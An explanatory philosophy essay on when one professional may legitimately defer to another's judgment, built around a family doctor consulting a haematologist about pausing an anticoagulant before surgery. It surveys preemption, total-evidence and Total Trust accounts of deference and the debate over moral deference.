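# When a professional may legitimately defer to another professional's judgment

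## What it means for one professional to defer to another

Deferring to someone means acting on their judgment instead of one's own. Professionals do this constantly. A structural engineer accepts a geologist's opinion of the ground without repeating the geologist's work, and a solicitor does the same with a tax barrister's opinion of a contract. The practice is puzzling because the professional who defers usually remains answerable for the outcome, even though someone else's judgment determined what to do. Philosophers study deference as part of the theory of expertise and testimony, and courts and professional regulators have their own rules about it.

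In a simple case from medicine, a family doctor has a patient who takes apixaban, a drug that slows clotting, for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can let clots form in the heart and travel to the brain. The patient is due to have a hip replaced. Operating with the drug still in the blood could cause dangerous bleeding, but stopping it could allow a clot to cause a stroke. The doctor phones a haematologist, a specialist in blood disorders, to ask whether the patient should stop the drug before surgery. He asks about the patient's kidneys and any earlier stroke, then advises stopping the drug two days before surgery and restarting it two or three days after. The family doctor passes this advice on to the patient, though she has not read the trials and could not explain why the drug should be stopped two days before rather than four.

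Doctors call this a "curbside", which *From Hallway Chats to Best Practice* (Gwiazdon and Stead, 2026) defines as a question that a specialist answers without seeing the patient.

### What the haematologist's answer contains

The haematologist's answer is partly information about how likely a bleed and a clot are. The best-known figures come from the PAUSE study, which followed 3,007 people with atrial fibrillation through planned operations at 23 clinical sites. All of them paused their anticoagulant on a fixed schedule, and for operations with a high risk of bleeding, such as hip replacement, it was the schedule the haematologist gave over the phone. *Effect of Direct Oral Anticoagulant, Patient, and Surgery Characteristics on Clinical Outcomes* (MacDougall, Douketis and colleagues, 2020) reports that 1.4% had a major bleed and 0.33% had an arterial clot between the first missed dose and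 the thirtieth day after surgery. Among the 406 who took apixaban and had a high-risk operation, twelve had a major bleed and one had an arterial clot. PAUSE had no comparison group that stayed on the drug, so these are the rates under one plan and do not show how much difference the pause made.

Whether twelve bleeds against one clot justify a longer pause depends also on how bad each event is. Surgeons can often stop a bleed, but a stroke may leave someone unable to speak. Somebody has to decide how many bleeds are worth one stroke, and this is a normative question, meaning a question about what ought to be done rather than what is the case.

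Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, show exactly where the value judgment enters. They ask how high a patient's risk of a clot must be, without treatment, before an anticoagulant is worth taking. Their threshold is

M = (V × H) / R

where H is the chance that the treatment does harm, R is the fraction of clots that it prevents, and V is how bad the patient thinks the harm is compared with a clot. Trials can estimate H and R. No trial can supply V, except by asking people. Suppose that a drug causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of clots. A patient who regards a bleed and a clot as equally bad has V = 1 and a threshold of 2.5%. A patient who thinks a clot five times worse has V = 0.2 and a threshold of 0.5%. If both face a 1% risk of a clot, the drug is wrong for one and right for the other, and they need not disagree about a single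 fact. The decision to keep taking an anticoagulant through an operation has the same shape, though H and R would then have to describe the days around surgery.

Doctors and patients set V differently. *Japanese Patients' and Physicians' Preferences for Anticoagulant Use in Atrial Fibrillation* inferred how much each outcome mattered to 152 patients and 164 physicians from their choices between hypothetical treatments. The patients treated a disabling stroke as 2.6 times as important as a major bleed outside the skull. The physicians' weights were different. So the haematologist may be right about every probability and still give an answer that does not suit this patient, because he has filled in V himself without saying so. The family doctor, who knows the patient, may be better placed to notice this.

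His answer also rests on a judgment that he knows enough to give one. This judgment is normative too, since it concerns what he ought to assert, and it is easy to overlook because an adviser who thinks he knows enough simply answers. Guideline committees make the same judgment explicitly. In *Peri-operative Management of Anticoagulation and Antiplatelet Therapy*, a British Society for Haematology guideline, Keeling, Tait and Watson give each recommendation a number for its strength and a letter for the quality of the evidence. They tell doctors not to give most patients with atrial fibrillation "bridging" (injections of another anticoagulant while warfarin is paused) and mark this 1A, a strong recommendation on good evidence. It was based on a randomised trial of 1,884 patients, in which 3.2% of the bridged patients and 1.3% of the others had major bleeding, with almost no difference in clots.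 They also tell doctors to stop warfarin five days before an operation that requires a pause, and mark this 1C, an equally strong recommendation on much weaker evidence.

For minor procedures, the evidence may not settle whether to interrupt the drug. *Continuous vs interrupted direct oral anticoagulants for minimal bleeding-risk surgical procedures* (Xiang, Popatia and colleagues, 2026) pooled 24 studies of operations such as pacemaker insertions and tooth extractions. Patients who stayed on the drug had fewer clots and fewer major bleeds. Neither difference was statistically significant in the randomised trials alone, and Xiang and colleagues suspect that doctors in the other studies had kept the healthier patients on the drug. If the family doctor had phoned about a tooth extraction, the haematologist could have recommended one course, said that either was defensible, or said that he did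 not know. Which of these he ought to say depends on how much evidence a recommendation needs.

The family doctor therefore defers in two ways at once. It is epistemic deference when she lets the haematologist's view settle what she believes about the chance of a bleed, and normative deferral when she accepts his judgment in place of her own about which risk to run, or about whether anyone is in a position to advise.

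### Deferring and its neighbours

*Deferring*, an essay cross-posted from the Effective Altruism Forum, defines deferring as adopting another person's view over one's own independent view, or instead of taking the time to form one. The family doctor deferred in the second sense, because she had no view about two days or four and did not try to form one.

Taking advice is different, because the person who takes it still makes the decision. If she had considered the haematologist's reasons alongside what she knew of the patient and concluded that two days was right, she would have done the same thing without deferring, and an observer might not have been able to tell the difference. British family doctors can put questions to hospital consultants through a messaging service called "advice and guidance", and O'Shaughnessy, Mulhearn and Bukhari (2026), in *Analysis of advice and guidance primary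 care queries to rheumatology*, counted 1,016 such conversations with one trust's rheumatologists in a year. In one typical question, a doctor whose patient could not take the usual osteoporosis drugs asked for the name of another. Despite the service's name, that doctor could have either weighed the reply or just prescribed the drug it named. Some cases fall between taking advice and deferring. In an example from *Deferring*, somebody lets friends' opinions tip a close decision between two jobs, but would have ignored them if the preference had been clear.

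Delegating means handing over a task. If the family doctor asks a nurse to ring the patient with the dates, the nurse carries out the doctor's decision, whereas a haematologist to whom the doctor defers supplies the decision. A reader who commented on *Deferring* would rather call the whole practice "delegating", as a reminder that responsibility for the outcome does not transfer. The reminder is fair, but the word blurs a useful distinction.

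When a family doctor refers a patient, the specialist takes the history, examines the patient and decides on treatment. If the family doctor phones for advice instead, the specialist offers a judgment but the family doctor still makes the decision. One person interviewed for *Barriers and Benefits of the Scheduled Telephone Referral Model (DETELPROG)*, a study of planned calls between family and hospital doctors, described the family doctor as "assuming more responsibility" under the arrangement, even though the two had agreed on the decision. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that doctors mostly asked for advice about borderline test results and referred patients with clearly abnormal ones directly. The choice has legal consequences, since failure to refer at the right time has counted as evidence of negligence, a point that *Legal and professional implications of shared care* makes about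 anticoagulation in particular.

A consultation by phone also limits what the adviser can know. The haematologist learns only what the doctor thinks to mention about the patient or what he himself thinks to ask. *Deferring* makes the general point that even if one person would decide better than another, deferring to them can produce a worse decision when there is too much context to pass on. The essay adds that this happens more often with questions of what to do than with questions of fact.

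A professional can obey a superior without accepting the superior's judgment. A junior doctor may carry out a consultant's order while thinking it foolish. The haematologist cannot give the family doctor orders, so ignoring him might be unwise but would not be insubordinate.

### Because he knows better, or because it is his job

The family doctor follows the haematologist because she thinks he knows more about clotting than she does. Professionals also accept each other's judgments because someone has to make the final decision on a question, and workplace rules determine who, which has little to do with knowledge. NHS Scotland's *Elective surgery guideline* makes the operating surgeon responsible for defining the bleeding risk, and a separate perioperative team (the staff who look after patients around the time of an operation) responsible for advising when to stop the drug. A team member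 who privately puts the risk slightly lower than the surgeon does will still normally plan around the surgeon's estimate. Accepting a judgment in this sense means treating it as settled when deciding how to act, which is possible without believing it.

*Deferring* distinguishes "epistemic deferring", which means following someone who knows better, whether about facts or about what to do, from "deferring to authority", which means following someone because of a social arrangement. The second category includes both obedience to a boss and arrangements like the surgeon's. The two kinds of deferring lose their justification in different ways. If the family doctor found out that the haematologist had confused apixaban with another drug, she would lose her reason for following him. The surgeon's authority to judge the bleeding risk does not end just because someone else is better informed, since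 colleagues need a single estimate to plan around. It ends when the arrangement is no longer worth keeping, or when following it would do serious harm.

People easily confuse deferring to someone's role with deferring to their knowledge, since the person with the role is often also the person who knows most. *Deferring* describes how a team's members can then come to believe an assumption they adopted so that they could get on with their work. The essay's remedy is to say which kind of deferring one is doing, for instance by telling a manager that one is following the instruction but thinks another course looks better.

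Knowing better is a relation between particular people. Brown (2025), in *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy*, distinguishes being an expert, a general standing that comes from training and competence, from being an epistemic authority, which one person is for another. The haematologist is an expert whoever rings him, but he is an epistemic authority for the family doctor if she conscientiously judges that his way of forming beliefs about clotting is better than hers. He may not be one for the haematologist in the next office. Philosophers disagree about how much of her own reasoning the family doctor should then set aside. Brown's distinction also limits what the phone call can justify, because being an authority on clotting does not make him an authority on what this patient most fears. Keeling and colleagues leave room for the patient's concerns when they explain that "consider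 bridging" means deciding with the patient whether to do it.

### Holding back

An adviser worth following does not always have an answer. Suppose the patient's kidneys cleared creatinine, a waste product, at 20 millilitres a minute, far below normal. PAUSE excluded anyone on apixaban with a clearance under 25, so its schedule is not based on patients like this one. The haematologist might consider both two days and four and find adequate grounds for neither. He would then suspend judgment, which means considering a question and settling on neither answer because neither is warranted. This differs from never having thought about the question, and also from keeping quiet, since a haematologist who is late for a clinic may decline to answer a question even when he knows the answer.

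Calibration is the match between how confident someone says they are and how often they are right. If a haematologist is right nine times in ten when he says he is 90% sure, he is well calibrated at that level.

A meta-level mechanism is a process that monitors one's own thinking and can stop it, slow it down or pass the question to someone else. It is called meta-level because it works on the reasoning about the patient, not on the patient's problem. Institutions can write something similar into their procedures. For example, NHS Lothian's *Elective Surgery* (2024) directs staff to ask haematology, or follow their unit's protocol, before restarting full anticoagulation after operations with a very high risk of bleeding, such as neurosurgery.

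A professional can have one of these abilities without the other. A haematologist might be perfectly calibrated yet never hold back, giving firm instructions even when he accurately says he is only 55% sure. Another might stop to look things up before every routine call because he can hold back but can't tell when he needs to.

### The claim that deferral depends on being able to stop

Sarma's (2026) preprint, *Agency and Architectural Limits*, claims that one human professional may defer to another on normative questions "because each possesses the meta-level mechanism to suspend judgment under uncertainty." The preprint makes this claim only in that sentence, which is also the only place it uses the phrase "normative deferral." Sarma does not define the phrase there, and it is not an established term. The preprint is mainly about artificial intelligence, and the sentence appears in a list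 of constraints on the use of AI, where it contrasts human professionals with systems that, Sarma argues, have no such mechanism.

The claim is still attractive, because if the haematologist would have admitted not knowing, the family doctor learns something from the fact that he answered at all. But the claim combines three questions that need separate answers.

Sarma treats the capacity to suspend judgment as necessary for legitimate deferral, since the next sentence concludes from the absence of this capacity that the condition "never holds" for AI systems of the kind the preprint discusses. Printed dosing tables are a possible counterexample, because they cannot suspend judgment, yet doctors follow them every day. One might reply that a doctor who follows a table is really deferring to the committee that drew it up, whose members could and did argue about what they knew. If that reply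 fails, either following a table is not deferral or the capacity is not necessary.

Sarma's condition, the ability to suspend judgment, is not sufficient to justify deference, although the word "because" suggests that it is, or at least that it is the main requirement. A haematologist may have this ability and still be years out of date, have misheard the name of the drug, or fail to suspend judgment at the end of a long shift. The family doctor would then have a poor basis for following him.

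By "each" Sarma means both people on the phone, so the family doctor must also be able to stop, for example when an answer does not fit what she knows of the patient. Sarma assumes that professionals have the mechanism and that only their use of it varies. Professionals do sometimes notice their own doubt. The doctors interviewed for *Barriers and facilitators for optimizing oral anticoagulant management* admitted that they did not always feel confident about how to proceed. Interviews cannot show, however, whether the doubt comes in the cases where they would otherwise go wrong. Sarma's specification also allows in principle for an institution, or a machine of some other design, to have the mechanism.

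## How much weight an expert's judgment should carry

Suppose the family doctor thought, before she called the haematologist, that one day without apixaban would be enough, but he recommends two. If she regards him as an authority on clotting, she could drop her own view entirely or give it some weight alongside his. Professionals face this choice more often than most people, because a professional who asks for advice usually knows enough to have an opinion worth considering.

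### Replacing one's own reasons

On the preemption view, the family doctor should set aside her own reasons for favouring one day. She would still remember them, but they would no longer affect what she believes about the drug. The idea comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that a legitimate political authority gives people reasons that replace the ones they would otherwise have weighed. Linda Zagzebski applied this to belief. According to a review of her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, Zagzebski regards an authority as someone whom a conscientious person will let "stand in for" her in trying to get at the truth.

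The main argument for this, which Raz devised, concerns track records. Suppose the doctor and the haematologist answer the same hundred yes-or-no questions about pausing anticoagulants, and the doctor gets 70 right and the haematologist gets 90. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on about 34 questions, and he will be right on 27 of those. If she always follows him, she will get 90 right. If she keeps her own answer in half of the disagreements, without any special insight into which half, she can expect to get only 80.

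Worsnip's survey of the debate, *Deference to Experts*, describes a more practical version of the argument. A perfect reasoner might manage to give her own assessment just a little weight, but real people tend to overrate their own judgment. They may therefore do better to give it no weight, especially if it deserved little anyway.

Constantin and Grundmann defend a limited form of preemption with a different argument in *Epistemic Authority*, a workshop abstract that shares Zagzebski's title. When the doctor learns what the haematologist thinks, she usually also gains a reason to believe that he has already evaluated her evidence, and better than she did. She may have reasoned from how quickly the body clears apixaban, but he knows that too and took it into account when he arrived at two days. If she now weighs her own reasoning alongside his answer, she counts the same fact twice.

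The doctor could defer to the haematologist just as well without speaking to him, after reading his notes on a similar patient. McMyler points out in *Epistemic Authority, Preemption, and Normative Power* that Zagzebski's first cases concern the authority of what somebody believes, not of what they tell other people.

### Weighing it with one's own reasons

Defenders of the total evidence view think that an expert's word is evidence, perhaps very strong evidence, which people should weigh with everything else they know. Jennifer Lackey is the best known of them. The standard case against preemption involves a doctor who has always given good advice but one day tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. The patient should obviously refuse. But she can see that the advice is absurd only by using her own knowledge of pills, which she is supposed to set aside under preemption.

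Zagzebski replies that the patient is more certain that nobody should take 4,000 pills than she is that this doctor is a good guide to her health, so she should stop treating him as an authority. This is plausible, since someone might be 99% sure that her doctor knows better than she does on any medical question, but 99.9999% sure about the pills. But the patient then needs her own view of the pills to decide whether to defer at all, so preemption can only apply to authorities she has already identified. Worsnip adds that the objection has less force against a near-consensus than against a single expert, because true scientific claims sometimes sound absurd to outsiders.

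Other objections concern what people lose when they defer. Dormandy (2017), in another paper called *Epistemic Authority*, argues that a person who has good reasons for a belief but doesn't use them is no longer justified in holding it. Dormandy would let the family doctor base her belief on both the haematologist's answer and her own reasons. Jäger, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), objects to what happens when both parties already agree. If the doctor had worked out two days herself, preemption would require her to replace an explanation she understands with the bare fact that the haematologist agrees. Jäger's alternative is a "Socratic" authority, who helps other people understand.

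In *Episztemikus tekintély* ("Epistemic Authority"), Forrai also reports Lackey's moral objection that this conception of authority allows some experts to exploit laypeople, as when doctors touched female patients improperly. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, still defends a narrower preemption thesis, on which people may rationally disagree with an authority in a limited range of cases. Patients are more exposed to such exploitation than colleagues are, though a trainee who depends on a consultant for a reference may not be much safer.

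### Accuracy as the test

One approach is to set aside understanding and justification and ask which policy would make the doctor's beliefs most accurate. This requires credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. Preemption then means that the doctor replaces their own credence, whatever it was, with the haematologist's.

It is surprisingly hard for a doctor to do better than copying the credences of an expert who is a better judge than she is. Following him except when she is certain that he is wrong would help only if she could tell when he is wrong, and on any question where she can tell, he isn't the better judge. If she instead suspends judgment whenever they disagree, and that means falling back to a credence of one half, she can expect to do worse than by copying him, as long as his credences are more accurate than that.

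A professional can do better than copy an expert's judgment if she knows something he doesn't, such as that the patient had a nosebleed last week that took an hour to stop. She should then believe what he would believe if he knew about the nosebleed. If he is still on the phone, she can tell him. Otherwise she has to guess what he would conclude from it, and she may guess badly.

Preemption runs into more serious trouble once she is less than certain that he is the better judge. Let w be her confidence that he is. A natural rule is to mix the two credences in proportion:

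new credence = (w × his) + ((1 − w) × hers)

Suppose an expert is 90% confident that a two-day pause is long enough for a patient. The professional consulting him would have said 60%, but she is 95% sure that he is the better judge. Her new confidence should be 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.6, or 88.5%. Her own estimate stops counting only if she is 100% sure that he is the better judge, and hardly anyone deserves that much trust. So preemption, which means replacing her judgment entirely with his, is almost never strictly correct.

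The total evidence view survives this, but it is vague, because someone who holds it could end up at either 88.5% or 65% and claim to have weighed everything. In practice, the two views nearly agree when w is high, since 88.5% and 90% would seldom lead to different treatment. The main difficulty is that neither view explains where w comes from.

Worsnip poses a dilemma about what an expert is. If experts are people publicly recognized as experts, they are easy to find, but some of them will be biased or mistaken. If experts are people with a reliable record, deferring to them is good advice, but few people can follow it because they lack the knowledge to check the record. The family doctor is in a slightly better position to check than the public, since some of the patients whose drugs the expert advised on come back to her surgery. She is also competent enough for her own opinion to be worth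 including. Worsnip suggests that people below some level of competence, such as amateurs reading raw climate data, make matters worse by adding their own assessment.

### When the expert doubts that he is the expert

The haematologist may be modest, meaning that he is not certain his own opinion is the one to defer to. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that modest experts pose a problem for the usual mathematical account of deference.

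Their example has two abstract possibilities, a and b, which two haematologists can illustrate. One of them, Dr A or Dr B, is the better judge. The family doctor wants to follow that one but doesn't know which it is. Each of the two has an opinion about the matter as well:

| | Confidence that Dr A is the better judge | Confidence that Dr B is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dr A's opinion | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Dr B's opinion | 0.4 | 0.6 |

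Write π for the family doctor's probabilities and P for the probabilities of the better judge, whoever that is. Write ρ for any particular set of probabilities that P might turn out to be. The bar means "given that", and the dot stands for any claim at all. The usual account of deference is a principle called Reflection:

π(· | P = ρ) = ρ

Reflection requires a person who supposes that the better judge has certain opinions to adopt those opinions under that supposition. This works well for a weather app. But if she supposes that Dr A is the better judge, she must share all of Dr A's opinions, including Dr A's credence of 0.7 that Dr A is the better judge. Her own credence in that claim must be 1, because she is supposing it is true. She can't have both credences, and the same contradiction arises with Dr B, who has a credence of 0.6 that Dr B is the better judge. If Reflection were correct,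 nobody could defer to an adviser who might be modest, meaning unsure of being the better judge, but people plainly do.

The most popular repair is New Reflection:

π(· | P = ρ) = ρ(· | P = ρ)

She now adopts the opinions that the better judge would have if they learned that they were the better judge. The supposition gave her information that Dr A lacks, so it is fair to give it to Dr A too. Dr A would then move from 0.7 to 1, which removes the clash.

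Dorst and colleagues agree that anyone who defers must satisfy New Reflection, but they deny that this is enough. If the table is changed so that each haematologist is 80% confident that the other is the better judge, Dr A's row becomes 0.2 and 0.8, and Dr B's becomes 0.8 and 0.2. The family doctor is undecided at 50–50. New Reflection still holds, because either haematologist would become certain who the better judge is on learning it, just as the family doctor does when she supposes it. But whichever haematologist is the better judge mistakenly thinks the other one probably is.

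Suppose each of the two has written a protocol, and she gains one unit of benefit if she chooses the better judge's protocol and loses one if she chooses the other. If she chooses for herself, she has an equal chance of picking either, so her expected benefit is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. If she lets the better judge choose, that person will pick the other's protocol, and she will certainly lose one unit. A principle that counts this as deferring to the better judge therefore permits her to defer to someone she knows will choose wrongly.

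### Letting the expert decide

Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to someone means preferring to let them make any decision on your behalf, with their probabilities, over making it with your own. They compare it to giving someone power of attorney, and call the principle Value. For every decision, and for every option O in it,

E<sub>π</sub>(S) ≥ E<sub>π</sub>(O)

where S is the policy of taking whichever option the expert's probabilities favour, and E<sub>π</sub> is how well the family doctor expects something to turn out.

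Value gives the right answer in both versions of the story. In the second version, handing over the choice of protocol is worth −1 to her and choosing for herself is worth 0, so she does not defer. In the first, handing over is worth 1 because the better judge always picks the right protocol. It also makes sense for her to hand over any other decision that depends on who the better judge is, because that person's credence in the truth is 0.7 or 0.6 and hers is only 0.5. She can therefore defer to the better judge even though both candidates are modest.

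Nobody can go through every possible decision, however. What she needs is a condition on the opinions themselves, which Dorst and colleagues call Total Trust. For any quantity X and any number t,

E<sub>π</sub>(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

E(X) is the expert's estimate, whatever it turns out to be, of a quantity X, such as the number of bleeds among the next hundred patients. If the deferring professional learns only that E(X) is at least t, her own estimate must be at least t too. Because this must hold for every quantity, it follows that if she learns only that E(X) is at most t, her estimate must also be at most t. Modesty does no harm because she doesn't have to match the expert exactly. For example, when she learns that the better judge's credence in Dr A is at least 0.7, she moves to 1, which meets the requirement because it is at least 0.7.

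Dorst and colleagues prove that anyone who satisfies Total Trust also satisfies Value, and vice versa. Suppose first that Total Trust fails because the doctor would rate the benefit of an operation at only 8 even if she learned that the expert rated it at 10 or more. Suppose also that the alternative is a treatment with a guaranteed benefit just under 10. Whenever the expert rates the operation at 10 or more, he will choose it, but the doctor would prefer the treatment. In all other cases he will choose the treatment, as she would. She therefore prefers to keep the decision, so Value fails too.

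The other direction is less obvious. Suppose that Value fails, so there is some option that she would rather choose herself than leave the decision to the expert. For each option, consider its advantage over leaving the decision to him. Among all the people who might be the expert, find the one who sees the largest advantage in the option that he himself would choose. Whenever the expert's estimate of that advantage is so high, he chooses that very option. Leaving it to him then gives her the same thing, so she knows that the real advantage is nil. His estimate is above zero and hers is zero, which Total Trust forbids. (If nobody who might be the expert sees any advantage at all, she disagrees with every one of them, and Total Trust fails immediately.)

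X has to be allowed to be any quantity, because testing only yes-or-no claims can miss cases where deferring is unwise. Dorst had conjectured that testing a similar principle on yes-or-no claims, including claims conditional on other claims, would be enough, but Husic and Fitelson, two of the paper's authors, found a counterexample. In it, the person deferring gives three possibilities probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. A bet pays 29 in the first and loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third. She expects to lose 0.26 by taking it, while every possible expert expects to gain at least 0.3. She would therefore be unwise to let the expert bet for her, even though she passes the test on all the yes-or-no claims.

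Dorst and colleagues show that a family doctor totally trusts an expert's estimate of a quantity exactly when she expects it to be more accurate than hers on every reasonable measure of accuracy. Greater accuracy on one measure isn't enough. In a medical version of an example they credit to Richard Pettigrew, the doctor thinks there is a 20% chance that a patient has a clot. She knows that an adviser will be certain of the clot if there is one, and will put the chance at 40% if there isn't. On the usual measure, the squared distance from the truth, she expects an error of 0.128 from him and 0.16 from herself. But if the treatment is worth giving only when the chance of a clot exceeds 30%, she should make that decision herself, because he would treat everybody and four in five would not need it.

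A further theorem limits the self-doubt an expert can have. Each possible expert's opinion must lie between what they would think if they learned that they were the expert and what the other candidates think. Doubt may therefore move an expert as far as their colleagues' opinions, but not past them. In the first table, Dr A's credence of 0.7 meets this condition because it lies between 1 and Dr B's 0.4. In the second version, Dr A's credence of 0.2 fails it because it does not lie between 1 and Dr B's 0.8.

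### Deferring on some questions only

So far the doctor has deferred on every question or on none, and nobody treats a real adviser like that. Dorst and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster, whom one trusts about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out old bananas. They call this local deference, and it has an odd feature that *Local Trust*, an essay based on their paper, explains with a forecaster named Alice. Her record is easiest to read as a count of days:

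| Alice's forecast of rain | Days out of 150 | Days on which it rains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 75% | 50 | 35 |
| 25% | 60 | 15 |
| 0% | 30 | 0 |

It rains on 60 of the 150 days, so someone who knew nothing else would put the chance of rain at 40%. Alice is overconfident when she forecasts 75%, because it rains on only 70% of those days. Someone who knows this should put the chance of rain at 70% when she says 75%, which violates Reflection. Total Trust still holds. On the 60 days when her forecast is at least 75%, it rains 45 times, which is exactly 75% of those days.

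A bet designed to punish Alice's overconfidence wins 28 pounds if it rains and loses 72 if it stays dry, so it is worth taking only when the chance of rain is above 72%. Alice will take it on all 60 of those days, winning on 45 and losing on 15, and finish 180 pounds ahead. A person who relied on the overall figure of 40% would never bet and would gain nothing. Even with this bet, it is better to let Alice decide than to decide without her. It is better still to hear her forecast, correct it for her overconfidence and bet only on the ten days when she is certain, which earns 280 pounds.

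None of this depends on Alice being modest, since she might have no doubts about herself. If one deferred to someone without such doubts on every question, Total Trust and Reflection would be equivalent. They differ here because one defers to Alice about rain but not about how good her forecasts are. For local deference in general, Dorst and colleagues have proved only half of the link between Total Trust and handing over decisions, and they conjecture the other half.

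### What carries over to professional advice

A family doctor can still defer to a haematologist who says "two days, I think, but my colleague in the next office knows these drugs better" if she expects a better result when he settles the question than when she does, and she may well expect one. How unsure he would have to be before he should decline to answer is a separate question. He also does not need to be perfectly calibrated. If she has noticed over the years that he overstates the danger of bleeding, she can adjust for that and still do better with his advice than without it.

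She should also trust the haematologist only on matters he knows about, which limits how far the theory can justify the phone call. When somebody hands over a decision in the way Dorst and colleagues describe, the expert supplies the probabilities, but that person's own values still determine how much each outcome counts. The haematologist's recommendation also includes his own weighting of bleeds against strokes. The theory would support her in accepting that weighting only if he were also an expert on which risks are worth running.

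The comparison of expected results also leaves out the effects of habitual deference. Worsnip mentions that people who always defer may never develop the judgment they would need to stop, and that groups often reach the truth more reliably when their members think independently. It is controversial whether such long-term harms could make it irrational to defer on a particular occasion.

How much weight an expert's judgment deserves doesn't determine whether the professional relying on it has met her own duties. Suppose two family doctors phone the same haematologist about similar patients awaiting surgery, trust him equally and for equally good reasons, and follow the same advice. If one of them never checked her patient's kidney function, she could be at fault even if her patient came through the operation well.

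## Whether one can defer on what ought to be done

Many philosophers find it strange to believe that something is right or wrong just because someone else thinks so, although nobody finds it strange when a family doctor believes a haematologist about the chance of a bleed. *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* (Matheson, 2017) describes Melanie, a historian who meets an ethicist called Maggie at a party. Maggie has spent most of her career on the moral case for vegetarianism. Melanie asks for Maggie's view but not her arguments, hears that eating meat is wrong, and believes it from then on. It would not seem odd for Melanie to believe a botanist who told her that a tree was an elm.

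Moral deference means accepting a moral claim because someone else holds it, without seeing the reasons for it oneself. Pessimists think there is something wrong with this, and optimists defend it. Their dispute is relevant to the phone call because the haematologist's advice includes a judgment about how bad a bleed is compared with a stroke, as well as an estimate of how often each occurs.

### Which kinds of deference seem odd

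In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) separates three kinds of moral deference. In empirical deference, someone accepts a moral conclusion because the adviser knows more facts, such as how much animals can suffer. In derivative deference, the adviser applies values that the person already has. In Howell's example, a believer wants both to be honest and to honour their parents, and a priest helps the believer decide whether to lie when the parents ask if they were good parents. In foundational deference, a person takes on a new value. Howell finds empirical deference harmless, derivative deference somewhat troubling and foundational deference the worst.

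The same advice to pause apixaban for two days could involve any of these. If the two doctors already agree about how bad a stroke is, the one giving the advice is only adding facts. If he asks what the patient fears most and works out which plan suits her, he is applying her values. But if he considers bleeding worse than the family doctor does, and she comes to consider it worse because he does, she has deferred to him about the value itself.

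A professional who acts on a colleague's moral judgment without believing it may not avoid the problem. Howell wears the shirt that his wife recommends without forming any belief about whether it looks best, and sees nothing wrong with that, but he suspects that the same policy would still be troubling in moral matters.

Deferring about what ought to be done is not always odd. Matheson points out that people can properly defer about etiquette, logic and which legal defence to pursue, though all of these concern what one should do or think. Deferring can also seem odd on questions that are not about what ought to be done, such as whether God exists or whether people have free will. Matheson concludes that deferring seems odd when a question is worth struggling with for oneself, because a person who simply asks for the answer misses something valuable, even if they should still accept the experts'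 answer at the end.

Most questions professionals ask each other resemble the one about the legal defence. The client wants to win, or the patient wants to survive the operation, and the adviser knows how to achieve that. Matheson's explanation also fits vegetarianism much better than a pause in medication, since thinking hard about whether to pause a drug would make few doctors' lives richer.

### What the pessimists think is missing

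Alison Hills, the best-known pessimist, thinks the problem is a lack of understanding. Melanie may know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't know why. On Howell's account of Hills's view, someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of why it is wrong and give one in their own words. They can also reason from the explanation to the conclusion and back, in this case and in similar ones. A doctor who accepts on a colleague's word that her patient should run a small risk of a stroke might not know what to advise if the next patient were a singer who dreaded losing her voice more than dying.

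The main difficulty is that people often lack this understanding when they judge for themselves. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, observes that philosophers trust their intuitions about trolley cases without being able to say how the cases differ, and hardly anyone objects. Howell imagines Ursula, who reliably does the right thing with the right feelings and seems admirable, though she cannot explain her reasons and leaves that to cleverer people. He also imagines Urkel, who has no moral intuitions and gets his basic moral judgments from an app. Urkel can then explain and apply these judgments as well as anyone, yet something still seems wrong with him. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* raises a different objection, that Hills's list leaves out what people learn from first-hand experience.

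According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Hills and Sarah McGrath also argue that people who defer cannot act in a morally worthy way, on the grounds that they do the right thing only because someone told them to. Howell thinks this confuses how a person learned something with why they act on it. Two children might learn from a priest that lying is wrong. If one then tells the truth because lying is wrong and the other because the priest said so, only the second acts for the wrong reason.

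Howell argues that the problem with moral deference lies in character. The app in his title, Google Morals, answers any moral question correctly, and a man called Gary consults it about everything because he doesn't trust his own judgment. Gary is conscientious, but that is the only virtue his beliefs reflect. A generous person notices when somebody needs help, wants to give it and is glad afterwards. Gary can look up the fact that he ought to give and still have none of these dispositions. Fileva replies that a method can fall short of what a perfectly wise person would do without being inappropriate, as with gut feelings, which people rely on all the time.

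Another explanation, which Fileva credits to Julia Driver, is that moral deference conflicts with autonomy because someone else governs what the person believes. But the person still chooses whom to trust. And if deferring does count as a loss of autonomy, it should also count as one when Melanie asks about the elm, so a loss of autonomy doesn't explain why only the moral case seems odd.

Finally, there may be nobody suitable to defer to. Reisner and Van Weelden (2015), in *Moral Reasons for Moral Beliefs*, attribute to Michael Cholbi the view that nobody can identify the moral experts. Checking whether an adviser has been right in the past seems to require knowing the right answers, and anyone who knows them doesn't need the adviser. Howell thinks the difficulty is real but not special to morality, since only a handful of physicists can judge frontier work in physics, and everyone else takes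 their word for it. One can also check an adviser's answers to questions one can judge, and then trust the adviser on harder ones.

I find Howell's second reply more convincing because it removes doubts about the adviser. Suppose a man with amnesia discovers that he used to think abortion was wrong. It would not be strange for him to take his former self's word for his wife's name, but it would be strange to readopt the belief about abortion because he once held it, even though he has no particular reason to think his former self was a worse judge than he is now.

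McShane (2019), in *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony*, also denies that moral claims are harder to pass on than non-moral ones. McShane argues that every major theory of how people gain justified beliefs from what others tell them gives the same result for both kinds of claim.

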